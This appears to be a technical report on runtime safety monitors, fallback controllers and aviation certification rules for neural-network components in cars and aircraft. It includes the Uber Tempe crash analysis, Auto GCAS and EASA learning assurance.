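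| 93.3 m | 60 m | Acceleration up to 3 m/s² |
| 73.3 m | 40 m | Constant speed or braking |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | Braking at 3 m/s² or more |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | Full braking at 6 m/s² |

If the learned controller outputs a braking command of 1 metre per second squared when the gap is 53.3 metres, the filter raises it to 3. The filter would leave a command of 5 unchanged. The car slows down smoothly, but the filter starts to restrict it much earlier than Simplex would. With a larger α, the filter would intervene later and more sharply.

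Finding a suitable *h* is difficult for an aircraft, whose motion involves many more quantities. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid writing one down. Their filter, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, and takes *h* from the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. It then blends the two sets of commands:

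command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

At the edge of the recoverable set, *h* is zero and λ is 1, so the backup manoeuvre has full control. Its share falls to 5 per cent when β*h* is 3. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

In September 2024, the researchers tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with a human pilot who tried to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the filter prevented both. The aircraft passed all 14 tests over five flights.

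Fourteen successes without a failure show that the approach can work, but not how reliably, since they are compatible with a failure rate of almost 20 per cent per test. In the researchers' simplified model, limiting the commanded g-force to between 0.2 and 4 g was enough, because the actual g-force could not overshoot the command. The real aircraft did overshoot, though only by fractions of a g. A designer can allow for such differences by setting the limit a little short of the point of danger.

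### Detecting obstacles without a neural network

All these calculations depend on the car's distance to the obstacle. If the pedestrian network supplied that distance and missed a pedestrian, the decision module would treat the road as empty and let the car drive on. The monitor therefore needs a distance measurement that engineers can verify.

The verified component also needs a requirement that it can check during operation. Alwyn Goodloe, a researcher at NASA, notes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that a monitor can check whether an aircraft stays inside a defined boundary, but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. Detecting something solid ahead is much closer to checking a boundary than recognising a pedestrian is.

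*Perception Simplex* uses this difference. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe it as the predecessor of their own design, which also lets the monitor use some learned outputs. In Perception Simplex, a neural network handles normal driving, while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A conventional algorithm groups the laser points into objects, and its developers could work out geometrically which objects it must detect. An obstacle at distance *x* is certain to produce a detection if its height *y* satisfies

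*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The required height increases with distance because the laser beams spread out, so a low object far away may return too few points.

Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 metres. The safety layer will detect any obstacle at least 0.7 metres high at 60 metres, which gives the speed limit of 25.7 metres per second calculated above. But it may not detect an object 0.3 metres high, such as a person lying in the road, until the car is 20 metres away. To stop in that distance, the car can travel at no more than about 14.3 metres per second, or 52 km/h. Designers therefore have to decide how low an obstacle the guarantee should cover, because covering lower obstacles requires a lower speed limit.

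Engineers can prove this perception requirement because it concerns heights and distances instead of pixels. It covers whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. The safety layer can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop, and Bansal and colleagues note that its caution can substantially reduce the car's performance even when the neural network is working correctly.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

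The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which monitors human pilots, has the best service record of any runtime assurance system. It prevents crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness in a tight turn. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes cause 26 per cent of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

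The system uses navigation data, a digital terrain map and the aircraft's known performance to predict a collision. It waits until the last moment, to leave the pilot as much freedom as possible, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override the manoeuvre.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS began its manoeuvre at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

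The US Air Force's Air Combat Command says the test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If the tests were independent and resembled real emergencies, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 560. The system was on more than 600 F-16s by 2016.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division announced that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s and gave the same numbers as a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the US Navy is also about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

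According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 per cent of these fatal crashes. A dozen rescues are too few to check that figure, and the count omits crashes that the system failed to prevent and pull-ups that nobody needed. Still, the rescues are strong evidence that a monitor and a simple fallback can save an aircraft when its main controller has failed completely. The pilot is also an unverified controller, so the safety argument is the same as for a neural network. But a network might reach dangerous states more often than a trained pilot, or reach different ones, and the F-16 record does not show how well the system would cope.

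The Boeing 777 uses a related arrangement with two flight controllers, neither of which is learned. According to Sha, the normal controller's software is complex and optimised for a wide range of conditions, while the secondary controller uses simpler control laws originally developed for the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

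ASTM International, a standards body, has turned this pattern into a standard practice for aircraft, F3269. The first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems in general. In the standard, a "complex function" is the part that developers cannot fully verify, which may be a neural network. Developers surround it with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks the data reaching the monitor.

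Only the parts around the complex function have to meet the assurance level that its task would normally require, because the safety argument depends on them. Developers also have to show that the monitor will act early enough for the recovery function to succeed, which in the car example means keeping the car inside the recoverable set. F3269 describes an architecture and what its parts must achieve, but developers still have to work out the recoverable set for their own aircraft.

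### Keeping the parts separate on one computer

The proof for the example car assumes that the fallback acts within 0.2 seconds. That assumption could fail if the learned component and the monitor run on the same computer, because a fault in one could affect the other. If the network delayed the monitor by half a second at 25.7 metres per second, the stopping distance would increase by 12.8 metres. The network could also change the monitor's record of the gap by writing to the wrong part of memory. Engineers prevent this interference by *partitioning*, which means giving each part its own memory and a protected share of processor time.

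To protect memory, Sha and colleagues give each subsystem its own address space, and the processor's hardware blocks it from writing anywhere else. Their design also routes the advanced controller's communications with the rest of the system through the verified safety unit, sometimes including its signals to sensors and motors, so that the controller has no direct route to the brakes.

They propose two methods for managing processor time. The operating system can measure how much time the advanced controller uses and compare it with an expected amount, which takes some extra computation. Or it can give the safety unit a higher priority, so that the unit interrupts the advanced controller whenever the unit needs to run.

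Suppose the monitor needs 5 milliseconds of processor time every 100 milliseconds, and the network gets stuck in an endless loop. If the monitor has higher priority than the network, it still runs on schedule, though it may have to wait briefly while the network uses something they share, such as a block of sensor data. If the operating system limits that wait to 2 milliseconds, the monitor finishes within 7 milliseconds, well inside the 0.2 seconds. Without such a limit, the monitor could wait too long despite its higher priority.

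Software partitioning relies on the operating system, so engineers have to verify that too, and the proof of the seL4 kernel can help with this. Another option is separate hardware. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on dedicated computers, so that these controllers cannot crash an operating system that the decision module needs. Sha proposes building the trusted part directly into a programmable chip, where operating-system faults cannot affect it.

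Separation also lets designers combine components with different assurance levels. Sha describes an aircraft whose flight guidance system is too complex to certify above level C. The guidance system sends steering commands to a level A autopilot, yet the flight-control system as a whole must still meet level A. The car industry has a related method, ASIL decomposition, which divides a strict safety requirement between sufficiently independent parts.

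## When does the separation between learned and verified parts fail?

Separating the learned component from its monitor does not help if both rely on the same wrong information. Even with correct information, a monitor can fail if its fallback is itself dangerous, if it intervenes needlessly so often that engineers weaken it, or if it has no rule for the hazard ahead.

### When both parts miss the same object

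*Perception Simplex* (2022) reduces the risk of shared mistakes by giving the safety layer its own lidar detector. But the safety layer cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, because finding lane boundaries is left to a learned component. It therefore treats everything in view as if it were in the car's path, and may stop for a van parked in the next lane.

Bansal and colleagues note that certification standards forbid a safety layer to use learned outputs that nobody can verify. Their Synergistic Simplex relaxes this rule for some outputs, depending on how each one relates to the learned obstacle detector that the safety layer guards:

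- An *independent* output neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection is an example, and the safety layer may use it.
- An *upstream* output feeds the obstacle detector. An example would be a learned step that cleans up the sensor data first. The safety layer may not use it.
- A *downstream* output, such as a planned route, depends on the obstacle detector. The researchers exclude these outputs too, because using them would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

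The analysis assumes that a fault in one component spreads to the next with a fixed probability. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault makes the planner fail, and *f*₂ the same for an obstacle-detection fault. Let *f*₃ be the probability that a lane-detection fault also corrupts the safety layer, once that layer uses lane data. If lane and obstacle detection are both faulty, the probability that the planner fails is

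- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ without a safety layer
- *f*₁ with strict separation
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ if the safety layer uses lane data.

The last formula contains *f*₂*f*₃ because the obstacle fault now gets through only if the lane fault has also corrupted the safety layer. With *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.5 and *f*₃ = 0.1, the probabilities are:

| What is faulty | No safety layer | Strict separation | Shared lane data |
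|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Sharing lane data raises the risk only when both functions fail. Perception Simplex guarantees the zero in the first row, and Synergistic Simplex keeps it.

That guarantee would break if the safety layer used an upstream output such as the cleaned-up sensor data, because one fault in the cleaning step could hide a pedestrian from both detectors. If the cleaning step and the obstacle detector are both faulty, and the two paths have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the planner would fail with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. That is less than 0.24, but strict separation guarantees zero in this case. It never covered lane-detection faults.

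Components that are independent in this sense can still fail from a common cause. Lane and obstacle detection do not use each other's output, but they use the same sensor data, and low sun could make both fail. Joint failures could then be far more common than statistical independence would predict, as with separately written programs. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with wrong lane boundaries is unsafe anyway, since it may drift into oncoming traffic. That is reasonable, but it makes the safety argument depend on a learned lane detector that nobody has verified.

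The researchers tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driving network called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs in each situation:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Hit it in all 10 runs | Finished all 10 runs |
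| Perception Simplex | Stopped in time in all 10 | Finished 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped in time in all 10 | Finished 7 of 10 |

With lane data, the safety layer could respond to an obstacle in the next lane by releasing the accelerator instead of stopping. Completed runs with this layer averaged about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the network alone.

These results support the design's logic under mild conditions, with clear daylight, no other traffic and sensors that always work. The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still. It also holds for vehicles moving away from the car, which covers much motorway driving, but not for a pedestrian who walks into the car's path.

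### When stopping is dangerous

In these designs the last resort is a full stop, which is safe in a car park but may not be on a motorway. Suppose the example car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with another car 30 metres behind at the same speed, when the monitor brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard, the second car stays 6 × 1.5 = 9 metres per second (32 km/h) faster than the first and hits it about four seconds after the first car began braking. The second driver needed a gap of at least 30 × 1.5 = 45 metres, and the monitor cannot control how closely other cars follow.

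The proof that the car never hits an obstacle ahead is still correct, but it does not cover collisions from behind, which are common for test vehicles. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal crash under investigation. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The figures do not show how many of these followed unexpected braking.

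An aircraft cannot rely on stopping either. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the approach to an air taxi that lands vertically among homes and workplaces. If something blocks the landing site, such an aircraft could hover, but this fallback may become fatal as the battery runs down.

One remedy is a better fallback, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder. But the car must then locate the shoulder, check that it is empty and detect anything approaching from behind. Learned components would probably supply some of that information, so the risk of shared mistakes returns.

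The other remedy is to make dangerous stops rarer by needing the fallback less often, though the remaining stops can still be dangerous. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer can send the planner the position of a missed obstacle and request a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check. Otherwise, the safety layer stops the car. Bansal and colleagues tested this in another simulator, nuPlan, with an obstacle in the car's lane. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs, because the planner sometimes began to change lanes before the safety layer would have braked.

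### Why developers weaken a cautious monitor

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one decision in a million is a false alarm, the car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours. If the driving software misses a real emergency once every 10,000 hours, the car makes about 360 needless stops for every useful one. Developers then have a strong reason to delay the monitor's response or switch it off, especially since each needless stop may cause a rear-end crash.

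Uber delayed its software's response for this reason. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
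| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched the label between "other" and "vehicle" several times |
| 2.6 | Changed the label to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | Changed it to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Changed it back to "bicycle", found that it could no longer steer around her, and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |

The car hit her at 63 km/h. For one second after detecting the emergency, the software held back its braking by design, which Uber called *action suppression*. This happened whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard or very sudden braking, and it gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.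 If braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Immediate, steady braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most the software allowed, would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so removing the delay alone would have helped only modestly, with an impact speed of roughly 50 to 55 km/h.

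The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Fortune (2018), reporting the NTSB's preliminary findings, quoted Uber's explanation that this would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report gives two technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module could not prioritise between two sets of braking commands. The fear of false alarms explains the one-second delay, but it may not be the main reason the factory system was off.

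Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but the British test centre Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a closed course with a moving dummy. The car again either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

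The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause. The operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The board also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators contributed. It accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in an experimental system, but found that Uber had removed layers of protection without replacing them. Uber's design depended on the operator as a fallback, but the company had no effective way to keep the operator attentive.

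After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between the two systems with a fairly ordinary engineering change, moving its own radars to another frequency so that the factory system could stay on. It also phased out the delay and allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe. False alarms are harder to eliminate, and a safety case needs evidence about them as well as about missed hazards, because people may switch off a monitor that brakes too often.

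### Hazards the designers left out

Uber's software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had tracked that person consistently as a pedestrian. In Tempe, it kept changing Herzberg's label. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road.

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its human operators had reported people crossing between junctions and been trained for such cases. The design of the main driving software still left them out. A separate monitor written from the same list of hazards would have had the same gap.

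A monitor that checks only stopping distance would, for example, let the car run a red light at an empty junction or ignore a police officer's hand signals. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a burning vehicle ahead when the car's own lane is clear. The monitor would find enough space and let the car drive past. Waymo uses a model trained on images and language to recognise that the car should take another route or turn round. Engineers could add a rule about fires, but the monitor would still need a learned component to detect a fire.

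The best way to address this weakness is to define the monitor's rule by the outcome to avoid rather than its possible causes. "Do not hit anything solid" applies whether the network missed an object, mislabelled it or predicted its path wrongly. In Tempe, a monitor that did not use labels and reacted as soon as anything entered the lane would have acted about 1.5 seconds and 28 metres before impact. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 29.5 metres to stop. It would probably have hit the pedestrian at less than 20 km/h, or missed her because she had more time to cross. The rule would have helped greatly, but it could not have guaranteed her safety because she was moving into the car's path.

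Designers can add rules for traffic lights, right of way and people in motion. Each rule makes the monitor larger and adds to what it must detect. AI-written proofs may make a larger monitor practical to verify, but people still have to think of each hazard, and the monitor still needs reliable information about it.

### What end-to-end training removes

In a modular driving system, a monitor can check what passes between the components. End-to-end training may remove the boundaries between them. Marco Pavone, who leads autonomous vehicle research at the chip company NVIDIA, says systems trained this way "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", in which engineers verify each part against its own contract and combine the results.

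A Simplex monitor can still guard an end-to-end network, but the designer loses some ways of making the monitor less disruptive.

TransFuser++, the end-to-end network in the CARLA tests, exposed intermediate outputs, including its estimates of lane boundaries, so Bansal and colleagues could pass these to the safety layer. However, it could not accept constraints in return. The safety layer could override the network but could not send it the location of a missed obstacle and have it plan a new path. The researchers therefore had to test that link in nuPlan with a different planner.

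Exposed outputs can also be misleading. A network may output the correct lane boundary without using it to steer. An engineer who checks that boundary has not checked what the steering command is based on.

### Where the companies stand

NVIDIA describes its rule-based layer more clearly than the other large developers do. A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief (2025) shows an end-to-end model running beside a modular system, with "safety guardrails" that send either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan to the car's controls. The guardrails can therefore replace the learned plan completely. In June 2026, NVIDIA described them as "deterministic, rule-based functions" that include automatic emergency braking.

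The Mercedes-Benz CLA combines an end-to-end system with what NVIDIA calls a "parallel classical safety stack". The combined system is a driver-assistance product, so a human driver must supervise it. An unofficial summary by Stellar Moments of a 2026 speech by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes an evaluator that gives control to the learned system when confidence is high and to the classical one when confidence is low. If that is accurate, the evaluator needs a reliable measure of confidence, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

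NVIDIA's evidence consists mainly of certificates and assessments. According to its 2025 brief, the German inspection company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's operating system and development process to the strictest car safety level, and assessors have examined 7 million lines of its code. This is evidence that the platform runs reliably, but not that the guardrails will catch a particular bad plan. The guardrail layer also includes perception, which NVIDIA describes as "safety-certified". The guardrails and the learned system could still miss the same pedestrian if their sensors, algorithms and training data are too similar, and a certificate alone does not establish that they differ enough.

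NVIDIA's newer driving model, Alpamayo, can explain its decisions in words, which NVIDIA says makes them auditable, but the explanations may not match the calculation that chose the path. In *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA still pairs Alpamayo with independent safety checks.

Waymo also keeps a separate layer, but of a different kind. Its main model is partly end to end, because training signals pass through the whole network, but it also produces explicit lists of objects and road features that other software can check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects pure end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to understand. Waymo's validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

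However, Waymo describes this validation layer as "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. The layer may be an effective check, but it does not fit the Simplex pattern, in which engineers verify the monitor. Waymo also says the model that generates paths produces "signals for trajectory validation", but does not specify how far the validation layer relies on them. If it relies on them heavily, one mistake could affect both the path and the check.

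Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. The interview includes no test results to support this, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start. Waymo has a strong crash record, and Waymo (2025) has published its criteria for when a release is safe enough. But the crash record covers the whole car, so it cannot show how much the validation layer contributes. The most direct evidence that the layers work would be how often the safety layer overrode the main system and how many of those interventions were necessary, but neither Waymo's two accounts of its AI nor NVIDIA's product brief reports these figures.

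Since 2017, Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, has promoted a set of explicit safety rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules include a formula for the distance a car must keep so that it can stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. They can be applied to any proposed manoeuvre, including one from a learned planner, but they take the positions and speeds of other road users as given, so they cannot correct for a vehicle that the perception system has missed.

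The British company Wayve trains one network to turn sensor data into driving. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, accepts that more data alone will not remove the network's errors. He calls for an end-to-end architecture that is also "functionally safe", with a safety case based on the car's behaviour, in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. That leaves open whether a separate rule-based layer would provide functional safety. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, refers to a "safety-by-design architecture" and to commercial robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026.

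Wayve's published evidence is strongest on adaptability. Slides by Simone Fabris report hands-off driving in 90 major cities within three months, including some not in the training data. That suggests the network can cope with unfamiliar streets, but driving with a person in the car doesn't test whether the system is safe without one. A Wayve job advertisement lists a clear and credible safety-case structure for its first robotaxi as a goal of the role, so the company was probably still developing its safety case at the time.

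Tesla moved from modular software to an end-to-end system because rules were hard to write. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that modular code had been much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. For example, a driver who has to cross the centre line to give a cyclist enough room weighs one risk against another, and no short rule covers every case. This difficulty is a good reason to have a network learn to drive, but a weaker reason to reject a separate monitor, which only has to rule out paths that would cause a collision and can leave such trade-offs to the network. Without such a monitor, the case for an end-to-end system has to depend almost entirely on tests and driving records.

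## What evidence do aviation authorities accept for learned components?

EASA has written a detailed procedure for the evidence it wants for a learned component, while the FAA works out the evidence with each applicant. Aviation authorities do not accept good test results alone, and they cannot ask for the traceability that DO-178C requires, because a neural network cannot provide it. Both EASA and the FAA have started with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

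### EASA's learning assurance

EASA developed its *learning assurance* procedure with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes camera-based systems for pilots. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 (2024) defines learning assurance as planned work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must perform as required, handle new inputs and tolerate disturbances.

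Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down from requirements to code, then back up by testing larger and larger parts of the system. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. In the first V, engineers prepare the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they put the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

Suppose a company is developing a network that finds other aircraft in images from a camera on a light aeroplane and alerts the pilot. The procedure would run roughly as follows:

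1. The company describes the conditions in which the whole system will operate, and then the narrower operational design domain of the learned part, such as daylight, certain altitudes and certain sizes of aircraft. A safety assessment sets the assurance level.
2. It writes requirements for the learned part, including measurable ones. The network might have to detect 99 per cent of light aircraft at a distance of 2 kilometres.
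3. It sets quality requirements for the data, covering completeness, representativeness and correct labels, and checks the data against them. It keeps separate sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
4. It trains the network and records the data, software and settings behind each version.
5. It tests the trained network on the independent set, estimates how well it will do on new images, and checks how it responds to noise and bad conditions.
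6. It converts the network for the onboard computer and shows that the conversion has not made it worse.
7. It verifies the converted network on the real hardware, then as part of the whole system.

The third step limits what the fifth can show. If 1 per cent of the test labels are wrong, the test cannot establish that the network is right 99.9 per cent of the time. For example, if the person labelling an image overlooked a distant glider, a network that also missed it would score higher than one that detected it.

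For the fifth step, EASA asks for a quantified limit on the error rate for new inputs (Objective LM-04). Limits calculated from the training data are useless for large networks, so in practice the company would probably rely on the independent test set. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss to support a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its detection algorithms. A company cannot also use its training encounters as independent evidence.

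Records from the fourth step provide a different kind of traceability. An investigator can use them to trace a faulty version of the network to the images and training run that produced it, and might discover, for example, that nobody had collected images of gliders in haze.

Developers can also choose how much of their argument depends on the training software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a developer who claims that the training process reliably produces safe models must qualify the training tools (Objective LM-03), which means showing that the tools are trustworthy. EASA prefers that developers rely on these tools as little as possible and concentrate on the finished, frozen model. If the developer later changes the onboard processor, the earlier approval does not automatically carry over, and the developer has to analyse which evidence the change affects.

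EASA has set out what developers must show but does not specify which tools or processes they should use to show it. Werner (2026) points this out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* and proposes a set of tools and processes. EASA's approach leaves room for better methods, but an applicant cannot be sure in advance that EASA will accept a particular test of representativeness.

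Issue 2 also initially rules out learned components at levels A and B, because there is little operating experience and nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the harder objectives at those levels. For *unsupervised learning*, which uses unlabelled training data, EASA will initially consider only level D.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA requires two kinds of explanation because engineers and pilots need different information. *Development explainability* is for engineers, certification staff and accident investigators, who need to know in detail how the model produces its results so they can look for errors and bias. *Operational explainability* is for the people who use the system. A pilot who gets a traffic alert needs to know at once where the other aircraft is, and a box drawn on the camera image may be enough.

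EASA also expects the system to record data during operation. Engineers can use the recordings to see whether performance is getting worse, and investigators can use them after an accident.

The development explanations are probably the weakest part of the evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps as one technique for vision systems. Rudin criticised these saliency maps because they can look much the same for a correct label and an absurd one. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the black box far enough, and expects extra safety measures for the remaining risk. These could include a runtime monitor, although a monitor for a traffic detector would need another way of finding traffic.

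### What is binding in Europe

Neither Issue 2 nor its successor is law. EASA applies Issue 2 through documents written for individual certification projects. EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0 confirms that the agency was already using its concept papers this way, through special conditions. A special condition binds only the applicant it is issued to. Everyone else has to comply only with the general airworthiness rules, which do not mention neural networks.

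EASA took the first step towards general rules on 10 November 2025 by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Article 108 of that act connects the act's requirements to aviation law.

The proposal uses EASA's *AI levels*, which describe how much authority a system has. They are separate from assurance levels A to E, which depend on how much harm a failure could do:

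| AI level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person decides and acts, with help from the system |
| 2 | The system can decide and act, but a person oversees it and can override it |
| 3 | The system has full authority, and any human supervisor is remote |

According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, NPA 2025-07 covers levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. For now, it excludes reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI.

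Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. At that point Europe had no binding certification rules specific to learned components, and there is no sign that EASA has adopted any since. A second proposal is supposed to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

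### Proposed Issue 3 and symbolic AI

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments accepted until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds level 3 systems and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into the W-shaped process because there may be no fixed dataset to check. The software's own actions determine which situations it encounters during training, so developers have to show that the training environment is realistic and covers enough cases.

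Issue 3 also adds *symbolic AI*, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules that people can read. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from conventional rule-based software, in which programmers write every rule into the code and can trace it. A symbolic system uses a reasoning engine to combine stored knowledge and reach conclusions that nobody wrote down.

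A system that recommends a diversion airport might contain one rule about runway length, another about fuel and a third about weather. An engineer can read and check each rule, but two sensible rules might together send an aircraft to an unsuitable airport. If the system considers 30 yes-or-no facts, no one can review its recommendation for all of the roughly one billion possible combinations.

EASA proposes a separate form of assurance for symbolic systems. Developers of learned models must show that their data are correct, complete and representative, and developers of symbolic systems must show much the same about their knowledge base. According to mefby, EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability in both cases. Developers would show that an output occurred within conditions the system was built to handle, instead of tracing it to a particular requirement.

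The proxy is less adequate for a learned model than for a symbolic one. If the symbolic diversion system makes a bad recommendation, an engineer can list the rules that led to it and fix the faulty one. A readable system can still need new kinds of evidence, but its faults should be much easier to find and repair.

### The draft joint standard

EASA's concept papers describe only EASA's expectations. Manufacturers would prefer a standard that, like DO-178C, both EASA and the FAA accept. The SAE and EUROCAE committee that wrote the 2021 statement of concerns has been drafting one, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

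The draft defines a *machine learning constituent* as one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. For the traffic detector, that would include the network, the code that resizes the camera images, and the code that turns the network's output into a list of aircraft, but not the pilot's display. Existing standards still apply outside the constituent, so the committee does not have to rewrite DO-178C or its equivalent for hardware.

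Inside the boundary, developers write requirements for the constituent, manage the data, design and train the model, and verify the results. They then implement the constituent as software or hardware under the existing standards. But checking each piece of software separately cannot show that the deployed model still matches the trained one. For example, the network might have learned from images with color channels in the order red, green, blue, while the aircraft's camera software supplies them as blue, green, red. Both programs could pass their own tests even if the network's detections became much worse. The draft therefore requires a check after the parts are combined.

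The first issue of the draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE covers only models trained by supervised learning, on labelled examples, and frozen before use. Developers still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if it results in an assurance level stricter than C. For air-traffic control software, which has its own scales, the draft goes one grade further than EASA's Issue 2.

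The committee presents the ceiling as a precaution against a new technology, and its members have not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The ceiling is also close to the limit of what a fleet's failure-free hours can show, so better test data alone would not be enough to raise it.

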